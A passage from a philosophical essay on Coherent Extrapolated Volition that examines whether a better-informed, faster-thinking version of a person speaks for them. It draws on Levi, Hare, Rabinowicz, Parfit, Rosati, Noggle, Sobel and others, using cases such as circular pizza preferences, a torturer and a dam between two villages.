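Levi remarks that his approach also applies, with suitable changes, to value judgments, but doesn't develop the idea. The abstract of his earlier paper, *Rationality and commitment* (Levi 1994), suggests he didn't expect much to come of it. There he argues that principles of rationality should put only weak constraints on the coherence of a person's beliefs, values and choices, too weak to yield substantial moral conclusions.

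The idea applies well to choosing means. If Fred wants the diamond above all and believes it is in box B, he is committed to choosing box B. It also applies to moral principles that people hold as general judgments. Someone may think it wrong to cause pain for a trivial reason, believe that lobsters feel pain, and boil them alive because they like the taste. That person is in the position Jones was in before he worked out who Sue's father-in-law was. They can stop boiling lobsters or decide that the principle was too broad.

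The idea of commitment works badly for plain desires. If you believe that it is raining and that it is Tuesday, you are committed to believing that it is a rainy Tuesday. But someone who wants to marry Ann and also wants to marry Beth isn't committed to wanting to marry both. Conflicting desires also needn't involve a mistake, whereas when two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false. A man who wants to spend Christmas with his parents and also wants to spend it on a beach has made no mistake, though he will have to miss one of them.

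So Jones's reason for listening to his faster self applies to only some of the changes that CEV's second clause could produce. Nora's concern for strangers rose from 5 to 9 when she read the famine memoir, and nothing she had believed or wanted beforehand committed her to that. If a year of thinking had the same effect, she couldn't claim at the end of it to be acting on commitments she already had.

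### Onions, pineapple and mushrooms

Transitivity is something like a closure rule for preferences. If you prefer onions to pineapple and pineapple to mushrooms, you should prefer onions to mushrooms. Arbital's pizza eater has the first two preferences but prefers mushrooms to onions. No set of scores could represent these tastes, since onions would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushrooms, and mushrooms higher than onions.

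Circular preferences can also cost money. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and will pay ten pence to swap it for a topping they prefer. They pay to get pineapple, pay again to get onions, and pay a third time to get mushrooms. They are now thirty pence poorer and have the slice they started with. Something has gone wrong, and giving up any one of the three preferences would put it right:

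| Preference given up | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Onions over pineapple | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple |
| Mushrooms over onions | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms |

Each repair keeps two of the three original preferences and produces a different favourite. Harman's point is more serious here than it was for Jones, because there may be nobody like Sue to ask. Each preference may accurately reflect how this person feels about that pair.

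The person need not even have been careless. Suppose they care about crunch, juiciness and savouriness, and prefer whichever topping in a pair wins on two of the three. They rank the toppings like this:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunch | Onions | Pineapple | Mushrooms |
| Juiciness | Pineapple | Mushrooms | Onions |
| Savouriness | Mushrooms | Onions | Pineapple |

Onions beat pineapple on crunch and savouriness, pineapple beats mushrooms on crunch and juiciness, and mushrooms beat onions on juiciness and savouriness. Each comparison is correct by the person's own standards, so more thought wouldn't reveal a mistake. The person could escape the circle by deciding that crunch matters most, but that would be a new preference. Arbital notes that experimenters can produce similar circles by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

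An AI could ask what this person would want if they learned that their preferences were circular, or which topping they would pick if offered all three at once. Arbital adds that the AI could instead work out which topping the person would enjoy most, measured by the intensity of the feeling in their brain, or let them choose their own toppings and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

It also lists some unhelpful responses, such as refusing to deal with anyone so inconsistent, giving them green peppers because the helper likes those best, or giving them pepperoni, which would taste best to them, although they are vegetarian. The pepperoni case shows that enjoyment can break a tie among toppings a person finds acceptable but can't overrule what they care about.

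Letting the person choose seems best for pizza. All three repaired versions of them want a pizza that isn't poisoned, so the AI can act on that and leave the rest to them, much as CEV acts only on wishes that different people share. This doesn't work when the AI has to decide for someone who can't be consulted. If the person is unconscious and has circular preferences among three medical treatments, for example, the AI could predict which one they would have picked from all three. That would at least be their own choice, though it might be close to arbitrary.

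### What no reasoner can finish

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed separately in 1936 that no computer program can always tell whether one statement follows from others. A program can list the consequences of a set of axioms so that each one eventually appears, but if a statement hasn't appeared after a million years, the program generally can't tell whether it ever will. No finite speedup changes this. Even if Jones has only a modest set of beliefs about whole numbers, no machine can fully separate what they commit him to from what they don't. An AI therefore can't define his volition as whatever he would want after drawing every consequence and expect to compute it. It needs a sensible way to guess about consequences that nobody has drawn yet.

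In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described a program that makes such guesses and improves them indefinitely. It works like a market:

1. A slow, reliable theorem prover runs in the background and announces new theorems each day.
2. For every mathematical statement there is a share, which pays £1 if the statement is true. The share's price is the program's current probability for the statement, so a price of 70p means 70%.
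3. The traders are all the computer programs that can work out their trades reasonably quickly. Each looks for patterns in the prices and tries to profit from them.
4. Each day the program sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount of money.

Suppose a simple rule keeps generating statements that the theorem prover confirms years later. If shares in those statements stayed cheap, a trader who had spotted the rule could buy them all and get richer forever. The program doesn't allow that, so their prices must rise before the proofs arrive. If nobody can quickly predict very distant digits of π, the program eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. In the long run, its probabilities converge to 100% for everything provable and 0% for everything disprovable, so it approaches logical omniscience but never reaches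 it.

The guarantees hold only in the long run and set no date by which the program will be any good. On any particular day its probabilities may contradict each other, and it is far too slow to use in practice. Clifton raises the further problem that somebody has to choose any ideal reasoner's starting assumptions. For volition, the biggest limit is that a share has to pay out at some point, and the theorem prover can settle whether a number is prime but not whether onions are better than pineapple.

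### Whether an omniscient agent could deliberate

So far the person has known some facts and lacked some consequences. An agent who knew every fact as well would face a stranger problem. Tomis Kapitan argued in 1990 that a God who was both omniscient and omnipotent makes no sense, because you can't deliberate about what to do if you already know what you will do. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, turns a similar argument on philosophers such as Michael Smith, who explain what a person has reason to do by what a perfectly rational, omniscient version of that person would do or advise:

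1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something can't deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.
4. So no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Baker narrows the first premise, since people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Certainty rules out deliberation only when it comes from another source, such as an infallible oracle or a complete scan of one's brain. An omniscient agent would have that kind of certainty about everything she would ever do.

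David Hunt had objected to Kapitan that this confuses "I will" with "I must". That you will mow the lawn doesn't mean you couldn't do otherwise. Baker answers that an omniscient agent really couldn't do otherwise. She can't rationally revise a certainty, or rationally decide on something while certain that she won't do it. Any alternative to mowing the lawn would require a decision she is unable to make.

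One reply is that she could set the knowledge aside while she decides, as a teacher grading essays ignores what he knows about his students' taste in music. But the teacher can do this because he knows that music has nothing to do with the right grade. If the right answer is whatever the ideal agent would choose, she has no prior standard of relevance. In Baker's comparison, it makes sense to aim into the wind to hit a bull's-eye, but not if the bull's-eye is wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

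Another reply, based on the advice model, is that the adviser might know everything about the person she advises but nothing about her own future choices. Baker points out that the two are the same person. To know everything about Fred, his adviser must know what he would do if he were ideal, which is what she herself will do. Without knowing this, she can't advise him in cases that depend on it. In Baker's example, the only way to defeat an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes you ideal. The adviser can't recommend the potion without knowing whether an ideal Fred would fight the demons or join them.

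Baker argues against theories that explain all reasons for action, and he leaves open whether his argument also defeats theories of a person's own good, such as Railton's. He grants that a test like Brandt's might escape, since it depends only on which desires would survive exposure to the facts, and a desire can survive without anyone deliberating about it. But then it is unclear why the surviving desires are an improvement, which is the problem Gibbard's example of the honest official raised.

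The best reply for CEV is to give up omniscience. Baker considers this reply on behalf of his own opponents and finds it unsatisfactory. The ideal agent could have less knowledge, less self-control, or slightly incoherent attitudes, and he sees no principled way to choose among these versions of her. Removing only her knowledge of her own choice wouldn't be enough, because the choice follows from the state of her brain and the laws of physics, which she would still know. She would be refusing to draw a conclusion she knew was available.

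That last objection applies only to a reasoner who could be expected to draw every conclusion. A reasoner with limited time always leaves some undrawn. Working out your own decision in full detail from your brain state would probably take at least as much effort as deciding, and until you finish, the question is open. "Knew more" and "thought faster" require only a reasoner with limited time. The AI may be able to predict what its model of Fred will choose, but that prediction is among the things it withholds from the modelled Fred. The arbitrariness that Baker objects to also matters less for CEV, which doesn't have to explain every reason.

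Whether to take something like the potion remains a practical question, since people might ask the AI to make them better informed in real life, not only in a model. To advise Fred on that, the modelled Fred would have to guess what he would do with the knowledge. Levi thought that people can't coherently assign probabilities to the options they are deliberating about, which he summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". But the modelled Fred would be deciding only whether to accept the knowledge, so he could estimate what he would do afterwards, as people do when they consider a job that they expect to change them.

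## Whether knowing other people's experiences in full would make a person impartial

If the AI gives its model of Fred everything it knows, Fred learns much about other people, such as how badly Steve's back hurts and how much Nora minds being alone. The Oxford philosopher Richard Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that anyone who fully knew what other people go through, and who thought clearly, would have to give everyone's wants the same weight as their own when making a moral judgement. Hare called a being with superhuman knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses an "archangel", and he expected archangels to agree about what is right. The first two clauses of CEV turn a person into something like an archangel, so if Hare was right, they would also make that person's moral judgements impartial.

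### Hare's argument

Hare thought that moral judgements are prescriptions. If you sincerely say that you ought to do something, you are telling yourself to do it, and for Hare that means wanting it done, in a broad sense of "want". Suppose you are considering an act that affects John. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. **Knowledge.** To judge the act properly, you have to know what it would be like for John, including how strongly he wants you not to do it.
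2. **Conditional reflection.** If you fully know what you would want in John's place, you must now want the same thing, just as strongly, for the imagined case in which you are in his place.
3. **Universality.** A moral judgement about one case applies to every case exactly like it, whoever has which role. If you ought to do this to John, then someone ought to do it to you in the case where the roles are reversed.
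4. **Balancing.** You now have several wants that pull in different directions, and all of them are yours. You settle the matter as you would settle any conflict among your own wants, by letting the stronger side win.
5. **Conclusion.** The same reasoning applies to everyone the act affects, so you ought to do whatever best satisfies all their preferences, counted equally. This is preference utilitarianism.

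Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, points out that the phrase "being in someone's shoes" is misleading, because we have to imagine having the other person's body, character and desires as well as their circumstances. Otherwise a patient man could excuse keeping impatient people waiting by saying that he wouldn't mind waiting himself.

### The car and the bicycle

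In Hare's example, a motorist wants to move a bicycle to make room for his car. Hare didn't give numbers, but suppose the parking space is worth 4 to the motorist. If the bicycle is his own and the nuisance of moving it counts 1 against that, he moves it without much thought.

Suppose the bicycle belongs to someone else, who has a mild aversion, of strength 1, to anyone moving it. Once the motorist fully knows this, conditional reflection gives him an equally strong want that nobody move the bicycle in the case where he is the cyclist. Hare's idea is that the conflict between two people has now become a conflict between the motorist's own wants. Universality requires the same verdict whichever of the two he is. His wish to move the bicycle is stronger than 1, so he can accept that the motorist ought to move it in both cases. If the cyclist's aversion had a strength of 6, the want he acquired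 from it would outweigh his wish to move the bicycle, and he would have to conclude that he ought to leave it alone.

### Whether knowing a desire means sharing it

Gibbard coined the name "conditional reflection" in a 1988 essay on Hare. Hare approved of the essay and wrote that Gibbard, unlike many writers, "gets me right" (Daskal 2019, *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*). Under this principle, if you know how badly a small boy wants a toy tractor, you must want that, if you were that boy, you would get one, but you don't have to start wanting a toy tractor yourself.

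Hare thought this was true because of what "I" means. He thought that calling a person in an imagined case "I" partly means taking that person's side. His view is convincing for suffering. If someone told you that you would be in agony tomorrow, and you replied that you knew exactly what it would be like but didn't object, people would suspect that you didn't really know or didn't believe it would be you.

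It is less convincing for other wants. Rabinowicz gives the example of a sadist. You may know that if you were a sadist you would want to cause pain, but that doesn't make you want your sadistic self to succeed. Someone who has given up smoking is an even clearer case, because she knows first-hand exactly how a craving feels. She still asks her friends to refuse her a cigarette if she ever begs for one.

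A defender could limit the principle to preferences that aren't corrupted or irrational. Hare drew on Brandt's idea of cognitive psychotherapy, which would remove any preference that couldn't survive exposure to facts and logic, but Daskal worries about combining it with conditional reflection. One difficulty is that the sadist's taste for pain might survive the therapy, as the alcoholic's craving did. We would then need another standard for which desires are corrupt to exclude it, and a full-information theory doesn't have one.

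Some people want too little for themselves. Suppose a servant has learned from childhood to think he hardly matters, so an insult bothers him at strength 1 when it would bother most people at strength 6. On Hare's argument, you should count the insult as 1. Daskal, who defends a more limited version of the argument, thinks that in such cases you may have to give people's interests more weight than they do themselves. That seems right, but it relies on a view about the servant's worth, and you could know everything about how he feels without holding that view.

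Rabinowicz suggests treating conditional reflection as a requirement of rationality for people who trust their own judgement in other circumstances. Under a similar principle for beliefs, if you know what you would believe in some situation, your present beliefs about that situation should match. Bas van Fraassen defended this principle in 1984 by showing that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But the proof works only if the situation has some chance of arising. The chance that you will turn out to be John, with John's body and character, is zero, so a bookmaker can't use such bets to make you lose money for not caring what happens in that case.

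### The torturer who understands his victim

Suppose we accept conditional reflection anyway. A skilled torturer already understands his victim well, since he has to know which threats frighten the victim and when the pain is about to stop working. Now suppose an AI supplies whatever knowledge he lacks, so that he knows exactly what it is like to be on the rack. His desire to go on has a strength of 5, and the victim's desire for him to stop has a strength of 9. By conditional reflection, the torturer wants, with a strength of 9, not to be tortured if he is ever the victim.

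Nothing in this stops him from turning the handle today, because his want of strength 9 is about a case in which he is on the rack, and turning the handle doesn't frustrate that want. The comparison with the motorist's own bicycle is therefore misleading, because in that case both wants concern the same bicycle on the same morning. G. F. Schueler pointed out this gap in 1984, and Ingmar Persson did so again in 1989. Rabinowicz calls it the No-Conflict Problem.

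Universality can close the gap in this case, but only if the torturer makes a moral judgement. If he says that he ought to torture the victim, he has to accept that someone ought to torture him when the roles are reversed, and his want of strength 9 prevents that. But he can decline to make that judgement. Hare conceded that an amoralist, who makes no moral judgements, doesn't contradict himself, and offered mainly prudential reasons against living that way.

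This is a serious limitation for CEV. "Knew more" and "thought faster" are used to work out what a person would want, and the torturer can want to continue without ever asking what he ought to do. The third clause might change him if he wished he were kinder, but he may have no such wish. He would then be unlike Harriet in *On the limits of idealized values*, who wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't.

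In *The Moral Significance of Empathy*, Jefferson (2019) treats empathy with suffering as an input to moral deliberation rather than an alternative to it. The torturer has this input in full, but he uses it to choose the next threat.

### Three or more people

Extending one want to all the cases also goes wrong when an act affects more than two people. In Rabinowicz's example, a professor learns that two students, John and Mary, are waiting at his office. He would like to cycle there because it is a beautiful day, and this preference has a strength of 4. Both students want him to drive because it is faster, John with a strength of 3 and Mary with a strength of 2. Their preferences add up to 5, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to drive.

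Hare's method gives the opposite answer. The professor applies his wish to cycle, of strength 4, to the case where he is John, and it outweighs John's want, of strength 3. He then applies it to the case where he is Mary, and it outweighs her want, of strength 2. The students' wants are never added together, because each belongs to a different imagined case. Philosophers have tried to repair the argument in three ways.

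Persson suggested that the professor pretend not to know which of the three he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. Cycling then has an expected value of (4 − 3 − 2) / 3 = −⅓, so he drives. Rabinowicz calls this "pretence in, pretence out" and objects that the professor knows who he is, so he has no reason to accept the conclusion for real. An AI could do the averaging for him, but the impartiality would then come from the AI's design, not from the professor's knowledge of his students.

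Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed in 1996 that the professor revise his preferences. He starts with +4, −3 and −2 for the three cases and needs a single number for all of them, since a moral judgement must be uniform. He should choose the number that changes his preferences least overall. The answer depends on how he measures the size of a change:

| How to measure the total change | Number it selects | Professor (+4, −3, −2) | Another case (+6, 0, −3) |
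|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the differences | The middle value | −2 | 0 |
| Add up the squares of the differences | The average | −⅓ | +1 |
| Count only the largest difference | The midpoint of the extremes | +½ | +1½ |

Only squaring gives the utilitarian average every time. If the professor counts only the largest difference, he gets a positive number and cycles. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarians don't care about fairness for its own sake. Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why their answer should depend on squaring. He also doubts that the reason for changing beliefs as little as possible applies to preferences. Giving up a belief means giving up something you think is true, but there is no obvious equivalent for a preference.

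Daniel Elstein suggests generalizing each want before weighing any of them, which Rabinowicz finds closer to Hare. The professor's wish to cycle becomes one consideration in favour of cycling in all three cases, and the students' wishes become two considerations against it. In every case the total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he drives. This gets the arithmetic right, but Rabinowicz says he doesn't know what entitles the professor to turn each want into a general moral consideration.

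The last two repairs assume a person who already wants a verdict that would hold no matter who he was. They may show such a person how to reach one, but they don't give the torturer a reason to look for one.

### Whether the boundary between people matters

Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap. He argued that when you imagine being John completely, with his memories and feelings, nothing of you remains in what you imagine. You are therefore imagining the actual situation from John's side, not a different situation in which you have become John. If so, the torturer's two wants are about the same event, and the stronger one should prevail.

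Rabinowicz finds this picture attractive but thinks it undermines conditional reflection. Conditional reflection was plausible because people care about themselves, including what would happen to them in other circumstances. But the self they care about is a particular person with a body and a history. If imagining John's pain doesn't involve imagining himself in pain, the torturer's concern for himself doesn't extend to it. So the torturer either imagines himself as the victim and has a want about a case that will never arise, or imagines someone else as the victim and needn't have the want at all.

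Other philosophers have argued that the boundary between people is less important than it seems. Derek Parfit held in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's survival consists of physical and psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. He reported that believing this made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's lives. Arnold Zuboff went much further and argued in a 1990 article that all experience is equally yours. If the torturer were convinced of that, he would believe he was torturing himself.

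These views could make an informed person more impartial, but in a different way from Hare's. The torturer would have to accept a disputed theory of what a person is, and knowing every detail of the victim's pain wouldn't establish that theory. An AI that listed Zuboff's theory among the facts would be settling a philosophical dispute for the torturer. Parfit's view also doesn't determine how a person should change. Suppose Fred's concern for his own future is 10 and his concern for a stranger's is 1. If he learns that the difference between the two futures is less deep than he thought, he could care more about the stranger's, or he could care less about his own and stop saving for old age.

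### Firth's separate condition

Firth made his ideal observer impartial by excluding certain interests and emotions, rather than by relying on the observer's knowledge. The observer can have an interest in saving drowning children, but not in saving one child because she is his daughter, since nobody could describe that interest without referring to a particular person. The same rule excludes jealousy of a particular rival and loyalty to a particular country.

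If Hare's argument worked on its own, an observer who perceived everyone's experiences would hardly need this condition. Firth also requires the observer to be "normal" in other respects, which matters because a being with no favourites might be equally indifferent to everyone, or might want everyone to suffer. Carlsmith thinks we can imagine ideally coherent agents who try to maximize suffering and make no mistake by their own standards.

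Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could satisfy all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act. The conditions would also be drastic to impose on a real person. If the AI removed all of Fred's attachments to particular people, the modelled Fred would no longer prefer his own daughter to a stranger's, and the actual Fred might well refuse to let that version of himself speak for the family.

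### Whether "knew more" makes people's wishes agree

Whether "knew more" brings people's wishes closer together, as Yudkowsky expects, depends on how much people care about each other. Suppose the people of an upper village want to build a dam that would be worth 4 to each of them. They believe that it is harmless. In fact it would dry out the fields of an equally large lower village and cost each person there 10. Here is how four upstream villagers would feel about the dam, depending on how much weight they give to a stranger's loss compared with their own:

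| Weight given to strangers | Before learning about the fields | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| 0.5 | +4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| 0.2 | +4 | 4 − 2 = +2 |
| 0 | +4 | +4 |

Learning the fact changes the minds of those who give strangers a weight above 0.4. The other two still want the dam. Their disagreement with the lower village had seemed to be about irrigation, but it remains after the mistake is corrected because the two sides differ in whom they care about.

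Some differences in whom people care about depend on facts. One of Carlsmith's characters, Alfred, wants his puppy to be happy, but would stop caring about its happiness if he knew that it was a simple robot with no consciousness. Someone who ignores the suffering of lobsters because he thinks they feel nothing may start to care if he learns that they feel pain. But someone who already knows this and doesn't mind has no factual mistake to correct.

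Knowing what other people's lives are like could still, as a matter of psychology, lead a person to give their interests more weight. The man who spent two weeks on an island with a gay man lost his hatred, and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* changed its readers' feelings about slavery. But the effect isn't reliable. In English boarding schools, many boys who had been beaten by prefects later became prefects and beat younger boys, although they knew what it was like.

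Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that ignorance of non-moral facts will almost never explain the moral disagreements that matter most. He mentions an eighteenth-century execution, described by Michel Foucault, at which people cheered as the executioner slowly tortured a man to death. The crowd could see that he was suffering, but Hare could reply that they didn't fully know what it was like for him. No crowd has ever had that knowledge, so history can't test the reply. Smyth also thinks that disagreement among actual people is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree. His examples are therefore a reason to doubt that better education would produce agreement, but they don't show what people would want if they knew everything an AI knew.

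Even people who were both fully informed and impartial could disagree about whose interests an act affects most. Hare assumed that we can measure different people's preferences on one scale, so that the motorist's 4 is really more than the cyclist's 1. One way to build such a scale is to have people compare whole positions, such as being Makena and eating meat with being Laurence and eating fish, where each position includes that person's own tastes. Harsanyi believed that everyone ultimately has the same preferences about such positions. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) accept that these preferences make sense, even though Makena couldn't literally be Laurence. But they argue that Harsanyi was wrong, at least if being informed and rational means only what philosophers usually mean by it. For example, two people might know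 exactly what it is like to be a contented hermit and an unhappy explorer, and still disagree about which they would rather be.

Yudkowsky also expects agreement for a reason that doesn't depend on knowledge. Hatreds tend to cancel out because they have different targets, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Suppose there are nine clans of 100 people, each of which wants to harm the next, and another 100 people who wish everyone well. A proposal to harm any one clan gets 100 votes for, from its enemies, and 200 against, from the clan itself and the well-wishers. So the well-wishers get their way although they are only a tenth of the population. But if all the other clans hate the same clan, the vote is 800 to 200 in favour of harming it.

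It also fails when the victims can't take part. Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would care about fairness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then support a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The rule wouldn't harm the 80%, and the beings don't exist yet, so they have no vote. The minority might still block it, because Yudkowsky wanted a strong, clear preference to be able to outweigh a weak, muddled one that more people share. But he saw a real possibility that the majority would get its way or exclude the minority altogether.

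If Hare's argument worked for what people want as well as for their moral judgements, this couldn't happen, because the 80% would know exactly what the torture was like and would have to count it as their own. Without that argument, the danger remains, and one of Yudkowsky's fallback options resembles Firth's approach. He suggested that if the first extrapolation turned out badly, the programmers might start again from "an idealized generic human with an initial push toward altruism". He was reluctant to go far in this direction and would allow them about three attempts, because programmers who keep adjusting the starting point until they like the result are choosing the result themselves.

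## Whether the informed, faster self is still the same person

In the main version of CEV, the AI starts from actual people, and a Fred who knows more and has thought longer speaks for the Fred who hasn't. Yudkowsky's fallback, an "idealized generic human", would speak for nobody in particular. The main version raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether Fred and the informed Fred are numerically the same person, that is, one person rather than two. The second is whether Fred has any reason to accept what the informed Fred wants for him.

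Whether the idealized self is still you and whether you should take its advice are separate questions. You have good reason to take your doctor's advice about your heart, even though she isn't you, because she knows more than you do about something you care about. You could also turn into someone whose advice you would want nobody to follow. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) imagines a course of events that leaves him physically the same individual but makes him a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. A metaphysician might say that the neo-Nazi is still Noggle, but Noggle would be disgusted by the man's aims. He says that such a change destroys his "integrity", meaning the values, commitments and character that make him the particular person he is.

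### Three versions of Fred

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known account of what makes someone the same person over time. A person at one time is directly connected, psychologically, to a person at an earlier time if, for example, the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences, carries out their intentions, or keeps their beliefs, desires and traits. The two are strongly connected if there are at least half as many of these links as hold from one day to the next in almost anyone's life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A man of 80 may remember nothing about being five, but each day of his life is strongly connected to the next, so he is continuous with the boy. On this account he is the same person as the boy, provided the continuity has the right kind of cause and nobody else is continuous with the boy in the same way.

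A Fred who learns that the diamond is in box B has changed one belief. He remains the same person on any sensible account.

Fred of the Islets, who comes from an isolated people and would need years of education before he could say how he wants an AI programmed, changes much more. Suppose he loses 5% of his remaining original memories, wishes and traits with each year of study. He keeps more than 99.9% of them from one day to the next, and after ten years he still has about 60%, which is enough for a strong direct connection to the man who started.

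After a hundred years at the same rate he would have 0.6%, and long before a million years nothing would remain. The million-year Fred is still continuous with the original, since no day broke the chain of connections between them, but he is no more directly connected to the original than Steve is. An AI could slow the loss by giving its model of Fred a perfect memory. Thirty years on the Islets would then make up about 0.003% of what he remembers, and he could remember having loved the place without still loving it. Arbital's version of CEV seems closer to this Fred than to the other two.

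The proviso that nobody else is continuous with the earlier person is a problem even if Fred has learned only about the box. While the AI runs its model of the informed Fred, the actual Fred is still standing in front of the boxes. One person can't be two, so the model isn't numerically the same person as Fred, although they differ by a single belief. You might reply that the model only represents Fred as he would be if he knew more, and that this Fred is the actual one in different circumstances. On either view, the informed Fred's wish for box B is an excellent guide to what the actual Fred wants.

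In one of Parfit's branching cases, surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, but it would be odd for him to think the operation as bad as death. Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, are what matter in survival, rather than identity. If he was right, an AI's builders don't need to settle whether the informed, faster Fred is numerically identical to Fred. They still have to decide how much of Fred must remain in an adviser who speaks for him, and why Fred should listen.

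### Rosati on whose judgement counts

Rosati starts from hard choices, such as between a secular life and a religious one, or between the arts and business. Whichever life people choose, they come to value some of what it contains. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that their informed self may care about different things.

Norlin illustrates the argument with a woman, here called Martha, who freely points out her friends' faults. She lacks empathy and barely notices that she hurts them. Her informed self needs that empathy to know fully what this is like for her friends. Their discomfort then makes the informed self want Martha to keep her criticisms to herself, but Martha may not care. Norlin compares her to a woman who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her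 wants her to. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thought that someone in this position could answer "So what?" to the ideal observer "without showing any contempt for reason or value". Murphy compares the objection to an older one against Rawls, that an agreement between imaginary people doesn't bind actual ones.

The comparison with chocolate is only partly fair, because Martha's informed self has learned something about her friends, whereas the chocolate-lover has learned nothing about pie that the chocolate-hater needs to know. If her friends are close to dropping her and she wants to keep them, she has a reason of her own to listen to her informed self, as she would to her doctor. The objection applies fully only if nothing Martha wants depends on how her friends feel. Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves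 wanted for them.

The premise that a person's good must connect with what they care about can also be disputed. Sarch (2010) discusses roughly this premise, that something can add to your well-being for its own sake only if you are capable of caring about it. He finds five arguments for it in Rosati's work and argues that none succeeds.

Severe depression gives one reason to doubt the premise. A man who can no longer care about his friends might still be better off having them. A defender of the premise could say that he is capable of caring, since he would care if he recovered. But in that sense Martha is also capable of caring about her friends' feelings, since she would care if she had more empathy, so her informed self's advice passes the test. If "capable" covers only what a person can care about in their present condition, the advice fails the test, but so does the depressed man's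 friendship. Rosati needs a sense of "capable" between these two.

### Loeb's dilemma

Loeb traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be linked to what moves them, and the epistemological intuition is that people's motives improve as they learn more. He argues that a theory can't fully satisfy both, because the more it satisfies one, the less it satisfies the other.

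Several cases in Noggle's article help show when idealizing a person starts to change more than their beliefs. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic to them. Dave is lonely, and a cat would make his life much happier, but he has never thought of getting one. Correcting Cathy's belief and informing Dave require no change in their motivations, since she already likes the idea of a cat and he already wants company. Someone who has never wanted to go to the opera may have to hear some, and perhaps study music, before wanting to go. A shy man might find stand-up comedy immensely rewarding if he could get over his shyness. Idealizing him would change his character as well as his beliefs, and it is hard to say where such changes should stop. Noggle supposes that he would want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, and an MBA if he became more worldly. To call either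 trait the correct one, he would already need to know what was good for him.

So the dilemma hardly arises in the diamond example, where the added fact helps Fred get what he already wants. It gets worse as "knew more" and "thought faster" go further beyond that example. The million-year Fred is an extreme case, with all the benefit of information but almost nothing linking his wants to Fred's.

Appealing to people's actual desires doesn't solve the problem. On one version of that view, something is good for you if it amounts to something you already want, so a cat is good for Dave because he wants company and a cat is company. Noggle objects using the example of a man who wants a minor career in politics. The man could have one by converting to extreme racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. That career would amount to what he wanted, so on this view the conversion would make him better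 off. To avoid that conclusion, you have to allow only changes that are improvements, which again requires a standard of improvement.

Noggle thinks philosophers slid into this position by treating desire like belief. Ideal conditions for belief can ignore everything peculiar to the believer, because what is true is true for everyone. But what makes you well off may do nothing for anybody else, so conditions that ignore everything peculiar to you ignore the person whose good is in question. There is still a reason to idealize a little, which Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values*. Idealizing lets what is valuable for you differ from what you now want, and if the two couldn't differ, you could never be wrong about what is valuable for you.

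### Advisers who disagree, and one who thinks you would be better off dead

Even if Fred has reason to listen to an informed self, he may have more than one. People's outlooks change over time, so an AI that extrapolated from Fred at 20, at 40 and at 60 could end up with three advisers who want different things for him. Sobel raised this objection to full-information theories in 1994. According to crazy88 and a co-author, each solution has a problem. Picking one adviser, say the one who develops from Fred as he will be 387 days from now, looks arbitrary. Combining several requires a way to weigh their preferences against each other. Claiming that they would all agree is a substantial prediction that needs defending.

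Sometimes a choice changes the preferences of the person who judges it. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, supposes you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you don't. If an AI asked, the married version of you would say you should have stayed single, and the single version would say you should have married. They could disagree this way even if both knew everything about the two lives. Bykvist argues that the problem is more serious than the lack of a stable standard, and that views basing well-being on preferences and desires are in danger of incoherence.

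Sobel's other objection concerns an adviser who has grown used to perfection. The adviser might see the actual Fred's life as you would see living with severe brain damage, and conclude that Fred would be better off dead. Death is sometimes better for a person, as crazy88 and the co-author accept, but the worry is that the adviser compares Fred's life with his own instead of asking how good it is in itself.

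Yudkowsky, in a second comment under crazy88's post, suggests that the contempt comes from a known quirk of human judgement. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people actually choose, we rate outcomes as gains or losses from where we stand, and losses count for about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. Suppose zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad, Fred's life is worth 20 and his informed self's is worth 100. From the informed self's position, Fred's life is a loss of 80, which feels like −160 to −200, even though it is still worth +20 to Fred.

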